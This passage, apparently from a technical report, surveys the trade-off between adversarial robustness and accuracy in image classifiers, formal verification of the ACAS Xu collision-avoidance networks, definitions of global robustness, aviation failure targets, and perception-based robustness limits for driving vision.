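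CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into a hundred classes instead of ten. Comparing each robust model with the most accurate model of its own year, rather than of any year, barely changes the accuracy gap, because ordinary accuracy had nearly peaked by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and peaked in 2022 on ImageNet.

The measured accuracy loss depends on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. A comparison with the same architecture estimates the effect of robust training on a given network. A comparison with the best ordinary model also includes the advantages of better architectures, which a deployer would lose by choosing one of these robust models. On ImageNet, this raises the loss from 8.5 points to 17.9. A company choosing between the robust model and the best ordinary one should use the larger figure, while one that has to use a particular network,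 perhaps because it fits on a phone, should use the smaller.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in Bunzel's data, which Amini and colleagues released in 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which is 5.9 points higher. The robust model therefore makes 6.4 errors per hundred clean images instead of 0.5, or about 13 times as many. Against the 95.34% baseline that Bunzel uses for a slightly smaller network of the same family, the gap is 1.7 points and the robust model makes only about a third more errors.

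The 95.34% figure is an approximation. Nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the smaller network, WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used the figure for a related one, WideResNet-40-8. Of the 184 models with an architecture baseline, 94 have an approximate match like this. If the substitute is less accurate than the right network would have been, the comparison understates the accuracy lost to robustness. One CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2 appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, but the counterpart is a different network. Using only exact matches raises both average gaps on CIFAR-10 slightly, but this is weak evidence of bias because it also removes more than half of the models from the average.

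The approximate matches for CIFAR-100 seem to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust model, at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The related WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, a much harder dataset, and against that baseline the loss would be 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.5 points is probably too high for the same reason. The 14.0 points from exact matches is the safer figure, though it covers only ten models.

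### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Developers can influence how much accuracy they give up. A common way is a training method called TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It starts from the fact that a model can fail the robustness test in two ways. Either it gets the original picture wrong, or it gets the original right and changes its answer somewhere in the neighbourhood:

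robust error = clean error + boundary error

In the ten-input example from the first section, the clean error is 10% and the boundary error 30%, which add up to the robust error of 40%. TRADES has a separate penalty for each:

training loss = error on the original picture + β × largest change of output in the neighbourhood

The second penalty depends only on how much the output changes, not on the correct label, so raising its weight β should make the model more stable but less accurate. Yang and colleagues tried three weights on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, and on Restricted ImageNet, with much smaller perturbations of 0.005.

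| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 improves both clean and robust accuracy, so 1 is a bad choice there. Raising it from 3 to 6 trades about 1.1 points of clean accuracy for 2.0 points of robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the same step loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy and gains no robust accuracy. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but a developer can't pick β from theory and has to try several values on the task at hand.

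A developer can also decide beforehand how much accuracy to spend. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, search for the most robust model that satisfies

clean accuracy > clean accuracy of the ordinary model − budget

Their search varies two settings of adversarial training: the neighbourhood size and the share of each training batch replaced with altered pictures. On SVHN, where their ordinary model was 99.3% accurate, the most robust model they found with no limit on lost clean accuracy had 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. When they limited the loss to 14 points, the search found a model with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. Choosing by robust accuracy alone would therefore have given up 14.7 points of clean accuracy to gain 1.7 points of robust accuracy.

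A model can lose slightly more accuracy than the budget allows. On handwritten digits, a search with a budget of 1.6 points produced a model 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one, probably because the search checked candidates on different images from those in the final test. There may also be no model that meets a very small budget. Duesterwald and colleagues let the user set the budget and give no reason for using 14 points for reading house numbers, which is a lot of accuracy to lose on that task.

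Both methods require training new models. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combine two finished ones, an accurate ordinary model and a robust model. Each gives a probability to every class, and the combined model uses a weighted average:

(1 − α) × ordinary model's probability + α × robust model's probability

Suppose the ordinary model puts all its probability on one class and the robust model prefers another. Let m be the robust model's margin, the probability it gives its own choice minus the probability it gives the ordinary model's choice. The robust model gets its way if

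m > (1 − α) / α

If the robust model's weight α is 0.5, its margin would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so α must be greater than 0.5. At α = 0.8, the margin must exceed 0.25.

For this to help, the robust model should have a large margin when it is right about an attacked image and a small one when it is wrong about an ordinary image. Bai and colleagues found that many robust models behave this way. Their method widens the difference by passing the robust model's scores through a curve with three adjustable numbers. They then choose the curve and α to maximize clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a required minimum. This is the reverse of an accuracy budget, and it suits a deployer who can better justify a required level of robustness than a required level of accuracy.

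On CIFAR-100, mixing gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. In Bunzel's list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a mixed model also comes closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points. The main drawback is that every image has to go through two networks. There is also more reason than usual to question whether the test attacks were strong enough, because the method makes the ordinary model assign all its probability to its first choice, which leaves an attack no gradient to follow in that half of the system. Bai and colleagues built special attacks to get around this, but a better attack could still lower the measured robust accuracy.

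### The forecast of a 90% ceiling

More computing power can raise clean and robust accuracy together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the record for robust accuracy was then 71%. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

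loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. The researchers also used the formula to estimate the effect of better generated pictures.

It was useful in the short run because it indicated that the record holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of the size scored about a point higher with the same computing power. A larger training run then set a new record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

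The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record model had needed a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extends so far beyond the experiments that it could easily be wrong, and it applies only to this type of network and this way of training.

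The human figure comes from a small test in which three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record model had misclassified. On average, they gave the original label for about 64% of them. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 pictures that the model had classified correctly, which brings the human score to 90.46%. The score is too high if people would have missed any of those. But the pictures had been altered to fool a robust model, and earlier work suggests that such pictures fool people more often.

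Many of the failures were on pictures that were no longer valid tests of the model. The team rejected 727 pictures because too few of four judges (the three people and the language model GPT-4) could still recognize the original object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter the true label therefore fails for about 7% of the whole test set. Without the rejected pictures, robust accuracy is 79.5% for the model and an estimated 96.5% for people.

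A model could still score above the human figure, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct even on the invalid pictures. Above 90%, a higher score may no longer mean better vision.

Robustness on the public leaderboard has improved slowly since the forecast. The 75.28% model from Amini and colleagues is 1.6 points more robust than the scaling study's record, with almost the same clean accuracy and the same type of network. The gain came from modifying the model after training, not from more computing power. The model was still the most robust on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, but the newest entries there date from 2024, so the comparison would have missed any later record.

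Other recent work tries instead to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training pictures on which a network was easiest to fool, where a tenth of the usual change was enough to fool it, and altered those pictures much less during adversarial training. Robust accuracy hardly moved, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable choice of change. Doing the same to the other pictures badly damaged robustness. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training therefore seems to add no robustness.

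Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found a similar concentration inside the network. When they adversarially trained a large image model pretrained on ordinary images, 5% of its parameters received about two thirds of the total training signal. Updating only 5% of the parameters gave robust accuracy close to or above that of updating all of them. They still called the trade-off "persistent" in October 2026.

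## Robustness over all inputs in an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the previous section still failed under attack on about a quarter of its test images. An aircraft collision-avoidance system has to do much better, including in encounters that no test set contains. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that a network is robust for every input it could receive. An early test case was a family of small networks for unmanned aircraft.

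### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

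The five inputs to each network are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has 300 internal units in six layers and scores five advisories, which are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use.

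Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought such testing was not enough for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested encounters.

### Safety properties, local robustness and global robustness

Each unit in these networks passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If the on-or-off state of all 300 units were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which a standard method called simplex could check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. The program Reluplex avoids going through them all. The user states a property, and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It starts with values that break some of the on-or-off rules and repairs them one at a time. It tries both states of a unit separately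 only after repairing that unit five times. Doing this for about 10% of the units often settled the rest. The search ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

Katz and colleagues used the program to check ten safety properties, each of which specifies a region of inputs and the outputs allowed there.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
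| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
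| Three other checks of consistent advice in a region | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 networks that violated the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the property itself was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real error that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

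None of these properties needs a neighbourhood size ε. Most of them restrict the advice over a whole region of inputs, whereas local robustness only requires the answer to be stable around one input. However, someone has to know which advice is acceptable in each region, and the proofs don't cover inputs outside those regions.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and five values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 under the ℓ∞ distance. Three inputs were robust at all five values, and the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The slowest proof took four hours. Katz and colleagues expected each input to need its own acceptable threshold, which is hard to arrange when there are infinitely many inputs. A single ε for distances, angles and speeds also makes sense only once they are on a common scale, and even then a change of 0.05 may matter much more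 for one than for another.

Global robustness, as Katz and colleagues define it, compares two copies of the network that receive slightly different inputs. If no input differs by more than ε, no score may differ by more than a second limit, η:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ η for every advisory

Checking robustness over all inputs doubles the number of units, and the check is no longer limited to a small region. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks, not for ACAS Xu.

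Later work has made this kind of proof practical for larger networks by accepting an approximate answer. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, track the difference between the two copies from layer to layer to calculate an upper limit on η. In their small worked example, the true maximum change in the output is 0.2. Their method gives a limit of 0.275, while the same approximation without the layer-by-layer differences gives 2.85. They certified networks with more than 5,000 units in five hours, whereas exact methods could not handle more than 64 units in a day.

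A limit on score changes is useful when the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, but less directly useful when it is an advisory. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object that a small change in the scores can still change the predicted class. If no score can move by more than 0.2, an advisory is guaranteed to stay the same only where its score leads the next one by more than 0.4, since the two scores may move in opposite directions.

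### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

If a classifier's inputs vary continuously and it gives more than one answer, it cannot satisfy the obvious definition of global robustness, which is local robustness everywhere. Under that definition, any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same answer. But if we move between two inputs with different answers in steps no longer than ε, the answer has to change during at least one step. The inputs at the two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different answers. A smaller ε requires more steps but doesn't avoid the problem.

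As an example, Izza and Marques-Silva trained a single-input classifier on the values 0, 0.3 and 0.4 from one class and 0.7 and 1.0 from the other. It classifies all five correctly, but its boundary between the classes is at about 0.695, so lowering an input of 0.7 by 0.006 changes the answer.

The argument does not apply if the possible inputs have gaps wider than ε between classes. Photographs of different classes in the benchmark datasets are that far apart, but aircraft encounters are not. An approaching intruder passes through every distance, and at some distance the right advice has to change from "clear" to "turn". A definition of robustness that forbids this change is therefore the wrong requirement.

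Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". That conclusion is too pessimistic if a weaker requirement would still be useful, and researchers have proposed three ways to weaken the requirement.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can avoid changing its answer abruptly if it declines to answer near the boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output, ⊥, which means that the model abstains. Their definition of global robustness is

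if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(x′) = ⊥

The regions with different answers then have a strip at least ε wide between them in which the model abstains.

To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues use the kind of proof described in the first section, with a limit K on how fast each class's score can change. Let j be the class with the highest score. The abstention score is the highest that any rival could reach in the neighbourhood, with an allowance for the fall in class j's own score:

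abstention score = max over i ≠ j of [ scoreᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε ]

Suppose the top score is 3, the next score is 2, and both have K = 2. At ε = 0.2, the abstention score is 2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the model answers. At ε = 0.3, it is 3.2, so the model abstains.

An answer is then provably stable within ε. Running this test at ε/2 is enough to keep inputs with different answers at least ε apart. If two inputs within ε of each other had different answers, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both and would need both answers.

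The deployer has to choose only ε. But a model that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the deployer also needs to know how often the model gives a certified correct answer. Leino and colleagues measured this rate on image classifiers with up to about ten layers, using the ℓ2 distance.

| Test | ε | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Their network, clean accuracy without abstention | Their network, correct and certified |
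|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

Training lowers the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.7 points, and the network then abstains on another 18.6% of images that it would have classified correctly. The neighbourhood is also small, with an ℓ2 size of 36/255, about a twelfth of the ℓ2 distance from shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

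The method's main advantage is speed. Because K applies to every input, the developer can calculate it once, before deployment. After that, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. The method only works if training keeps K small. K was at most 15.8 for the specially trained network, but over ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which would make that network abstain on practically every input.

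The guarantee also depends on calculating K correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Many of these programs estimate K by power iteration, a repeated calculation that approaches the true value from below. If it stops too early, the estimate is too small and the program certifies answers that are not robust. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it meets its specification. Reluplex has a related weakness because it uses rounded arithmetic, and its safeguards reduce but do not eliminate the risk of a false proof.

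Abstention is harder to use in an aircraft than in an image classifier, because the aircraft has to do something. When the network abstains, the aircraft could fall back on the old table, the previous advisory or a human pilot. But the network and its fallback together can still give more than one answer, so the stepping argument applies to them too. For example, if the fallback is always to turn, the boundary between "clear" and "turn" moves to the edge of the strip where the network abstains. Abstention is therefore worthwhile only if the fallback makes better decisions than the network near the boundary, or if either decision is safe there.

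### Requiring robustness only for confident answers

Another approach leaves the answers alone and exempts those that the model gives with low confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require that

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and confidence(x) > κ, then f(x′) = f(x)

Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts. The deployer has to choose κ as well as ε, and may set a different ε for each input feature.

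Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 units that make predictions from tables of personal data. One of them sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks with 71% accuracy. At confidence levels below 0.7, the verifier found small input changes that altered the network's answer. Above 0.75, it proved that no allowed change could alter the answer, even at the larger distances tested. Finding this threshold by repeated halving took 45 seconds.

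Two other networks, which predict income and success in law exams, were robust for all confidence levels above 0.5, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. A model with two classes always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so such a proof covers every input except ties. By the stepping argument, the answer could then hardly depend on any continuous input. Either the continuous inputs make practically no difference to these networks' answers, or the proofs started from a confidence slightly above 0.5.

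The method would be difficult to apply to ACAS Xu. To make the proof manageable, Athavale and colleagues approximate the formula that turns scores into probabilities, and the error grows with the number of classes n:

largest error ≈ (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The bound on the error in the approximate confidence is practically zero for two classes and about 0.17 for three, and it would be about 0.33 for five advisories. Since the proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, it could guarantee only advisories with a confidence above about 0.83. The ACAS Xu networks are also six times as large as the largest network that Athavale and colleagues tested.

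A deployer can make this requirement easier to meet by raising κ, because the guarantee then covers fewer inputs. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence on every input passes even if it is not robust. The same κ also means different things for different models. If a two-class model scores its chosen class one point above the other, its confidence is 73%. Doubling all the scores raises the confidence to 88% without changing any answers. A requirement should therefore state the share of real inputs on which the model's confidence must exceed κ, and the developer should check that, for example, answers given with 88% confidence are right about 88% of the time.

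In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) define confidence as the gap between the network's highest score and the next highest. Their program looks for the smallest gap above which no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer, so the deployer doesn't have to choose a threshold. The deployer does choose which changes to allow, and these can include rotations, shifts, changes in brightness and small changes to every pixel. The program tightens upper and lower bounds on the smallest gap as it runs, so it gives a usable range even if it runs out of time.

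The tests used image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 units and a three-hour limit. The remaining range was 1.9 wide on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Checking the 70,000 images in a dataset instead gave a threshold that was on average 9.2 times too low, because the images did not include the worst cases.

A guarantee that covers every possible image can be too strict to be useful. For the smallest MNIST network and a brightness increase of up to 0.25, the guarantee required a confidence gap that averaged 28% of the largest gap the network could produce. The most confident image in the dataset reached 29%, so the guarantee covered hardly any real digits. For the images in the dataset alone, the lowest sufficient threshold was 8%. Images of meaningless noise may explain the difference. The proof has to include them because nobody can define precisely which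 images are meaningful. Covering all inputs makes more sense for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also let the deployer forbid only certain changes of answer, such as from dog to truck but not from dog to cat. Applied to ACAS Xu, this could permit a change from "weak left" to "strong left" while forbidding one from "strong left" to "clear". This would match the danger better than treating every change of advisory as a failure.

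### Requiring robustness for almost all inputs

The third approach accepts rare failures. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw random inputs, measure how far each one is from the nearest input with a different answer, and use the results to guarantee that

P[ distance to a different answer < ε, given confidence ≥ κ ] < q

The deployer has to choose three values: the tolerated failure rate q, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, and the minimum share of inputs in the confident group. One sample then gives a guaranteed ε for every value of κ that enough inputs reach.

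In their main experiments, Blohm and colleagues set q at 1%, with a 1% chance of a wrong guarantee, for groups making up at least 1% of inputs, which required 989,534 images. If ε and κ had been fixed in advance, about 46,000 images without a failure would have been enough, so covering all values of ε and κ at once multiplies the sample by about 20. Network size affects only the time each check takes, not the number of samples. The largest network had about 9.5 million parameters, far too many for exact global proofs.

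Blohm and colleagues checked the guarantees on separate test images in 230 runs, and 211 were consistent with them. Some of the other 19 may be due to the way they drew the samples, which was to add random noise to existing images. The method assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. If the two distributions differ by Λ, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than Λ, the guaranteed failure rate rises to

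(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ)

for the settings above. With Λ = 0 this is 1%, but with Λ = 0.001 it is already 12%. The checks also have to find the nearest change of answer. Where Blohm and colleagues used an attack for this instead of a proof, a failure that the attack missed would not count.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, introduce tolerance in two places. For each input they estimate the share of its neighbourhood on which the model fails, and they call the input acceptable if this share is at most t. The cumulative robustness function is the share of acceptable inputs:

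R(t) = P[ failing share of the neighbourhood ≤ t ]

Suppose that, of ten inputs, six have a failing share of zero, two have 0.001, one has 0.01 and one has 0.3. Then R(0) = 60%, R(0.001) = 80% and R(0.01) = 90%. The deployer chooses t and how far R(t) may fall below the best achievable value. A positive t suits random changes such as sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

Li and colleagues also have to specify where the inputs come from. They propose that experts build a probabilistic program to generate realistic examples of each class. They reject uniform sampling over all possible images because most of those would be noise. For ACAS Xu, the program would model how aircraft actually encounter each other, and the guarantee would only be as good as that model.

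### Samples needed to rule out rare failures

The zero-failure bound from the section on phone locks gives the number of clean samples needed to rule out a failure rate p. At 99.9% confidence it is

N ≈ ln(1000) / p ≈ 6.9 / p

Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 69,000 samples without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 92,000 samples. Certifying a rate below 1 in a billion takes about 6.9 billion samples without a failure. If each sample needed a robustness proof lasting one second, one computer would take about 219 years to finish. Even if none of the 1.5 million simulated encounters had gone wrong, they could not certify a failure rate below about 1 in 217,000 encounters.

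The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and represent the encounters the aircraft will have in service. Suppose one encounter in a million involves something the simulator never generates, such as an intruder with a faulty transponder, and the network always fails in these encounters. The true failure rate is then at least one in a million, however many billions of simulated encounters go well. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, the simulator must accurately model events that rare, and flight records may contain no examples of them.

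Developers also need new encounters for the final test. If they retrain the network after each failure and test it again on the same encounters, it will eventually pass, but the bound will no longer apply.

### Aviation's failure targets per flight hour

Aviation has long had numerical targets for failures. For large passenger aircraft, European and US guidance sets the acceptable average probability of a failure condition according to its consequences:

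| Consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The guidance gives a reason for the last figure. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Like Google's 7% limit on spoofs, this target is based on current practice, and the figure of 100 is an assumption. But the calculation starts from actual accidents, so anyone can see how the target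 would change if the accident rate or the number of conditions were different.

A failure rate per input does not convert directly into a rate per flight hour. Successive inputs are nearly the same, so errors come in runs, and the next second's advice may correct a brief error before it does any harm. If errors were instead independent and every one caused a crash, a network that gives advice once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, could make only one error in 3.6 trillion answers. Demonstrating that would take about 25 trillion error-free samples.

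It is more sensible to count encounters:

collisions per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × P[ bad advice in an encounter ] × P[ collision, given bad advice ]

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous encounter happens once in 1,000 hours and bad advice leads to a collision one time in ten. A target of one collision per billion hours then allows bad advice in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. About 690,000 simulated encounters without bad advice would be enough to test for that rate, fewer than the 1.5 million already used for earlier versions. Real rates would depend on the airspace and on other protections such as air traffic control. Unmanned aircraft may have different targets, since nobody is on board.

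A network can also fail a local robustness check without giving bad advice, because two nearby inputs may get different advisories that are both safe. A stable advisory can still be wrong. Robustness rates can therefore help locate faults, but a safety calculation requires the probability of a dangerous outcome.

For conventional aircraft software, regulators require stricter development and checking where an error would have worse consequences, rather than tests showing that the software meets these targets. A program always does the same thing with the same input, and regulators do not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of its remaining errors. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This is difficult for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

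### European and US rules for machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more detailed requirements for machine learning than its US counterpart. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, and to verify that the trained model is stable throughout them and robust in adverse conditions. The paper does not prescribe a general ε or failure rate. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

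The US Federal Aviation Administration published a nonbinding roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also relies on industry standards, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint one for machine learning in aviation. The ACAS Xu networks are fixed models, the easier category, but their developers would still have to justify which input region to cover, which changes the networks should tolerate and what failure rate to accept.

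## Image changes that people can see through, and vision for driving

The aircraft network's five inputs have known physical ranges, but nobody can write down which combinations of a car camera's millions of pixel values show a road. Rain, glare and blur also change a picture far more than the 8/255 limit used in the image benchmarks, often without stopping a driver from seeing the car in front. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing the limit on human perception, so that a change that does not affect what a person recognises in a picture should not affect what the model recognises either.

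### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu and colleagues chose eight kinds of image change that simulate some of the hazards on a checklist for computer vision. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw both the original and altered versions of a picture. For ImageNet photographs, this produced 40,000 answers on altered versions and 40,000 on originals.

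The team also needed to measure how much each picture had changed to the eye. The setting of an editing tool is a poor guide, because brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. They used

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 if nothing of the original is left. In the paper's examples, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a heavily blurred one 0.985.

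To find the largest change that people tolerate, Hu and colleagues grouped the altered pictures into intervals of Δv and compared people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. The limit is the point where a statistical test first detects a drop. They set a second limit in the same way for consistency, the share of pictures that get the same answer before and after the change. They repeated the experiment on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures with four of the changes.

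| Change | Accuracy limit, ImageNet | Consistency limit, ImageNet | Accuracy limit, CIFAR-10 | Consistency limit, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
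| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

The paper's text gives two slightly different ImageNet limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. Most of the limits are very large. By this measure, people could still pick out cars when blur had removed nearly all the visual information. The limits also depend on the pictures, since people tolerated much less compression and frost on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Neither dataset consists of driving footage, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras and road scenes.

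The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. If people are right about 95% of the originals, a drop in accuracy has to reach about 3.6 points to be statistically significant in an interval with 100 answers, but only 1.1 points in one with 1,000. A larger experiment would therefore tend to produce stricter limits, even though people's eyesight had not changed. Fixing a tolerable drop in advance, like the margin in a non-inferiority trial, would avoid this.

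### Two requirements for the model

Write t₁ for the human accuracy limit and t₂ for the consistency limit. Hu and colleagues require that

accuracy on pictures with Δv ≤ t₁ is at least the accuracy on the originals

consistency on pictures with Δv ≤ t₂ is at least the consistency on barely changed pictures

Testers can check the second requirement without labeled images, which makes it useful for road footage. Both requirements compare the model's behavior on changed images with its behavior on the originals, so a model with 60% accuracy on the originals passes the first requirement if its accuracy is still 60% after the change. A deployer therefore needs a separate threshold for clean accuracy.

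None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. The failures varied greatly in size. One ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 99.70% to 99.59% under random noise, while a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 99.36% to 91.33% under changes in contrast.

The test held models to a stricter standard than people. A change counted as tolerable for people unless the data showed a drop in accuracy, but a model failed unless the data ruled out a drop. A model whose accuracy did not change would pass only about 5% of the time. That no model passed is therefore weak evidence that models handle these changes worse than people do, though a drop of eight points is clearly real.

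Accuracy is also a crude measure here. About ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are cars. If the test images were a representative sample of ImageNet, a model that never answered "car" would be about 99% accurate, and no change to the images would lower its score.

Hu and colleagues report that the consistency check exposed a CIFAR-10 model that stays accurate under JPEG compression but often changes its answers. Their figures contradict each other, which makes the finding doubtful. When there are only two possible answers, an answer can change only if the model is wrong either before or after the picture is altered. This model was wrong on 0.6% of originals and 3.4% of altered pictures, so at most 4.0% of its answers could have changed, but they report 6.35%. Another model lost 4.8 points of accuracy while reportedly changing only 2.3% of its answers, which is also impossible.

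### Where people and models fail differently

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 7,718 people, 14 kinds of change and 16 object categories. They plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for 21 models, then scored each model by how much of the area under the human curve it covered, instead of giving it a pass or a fail.

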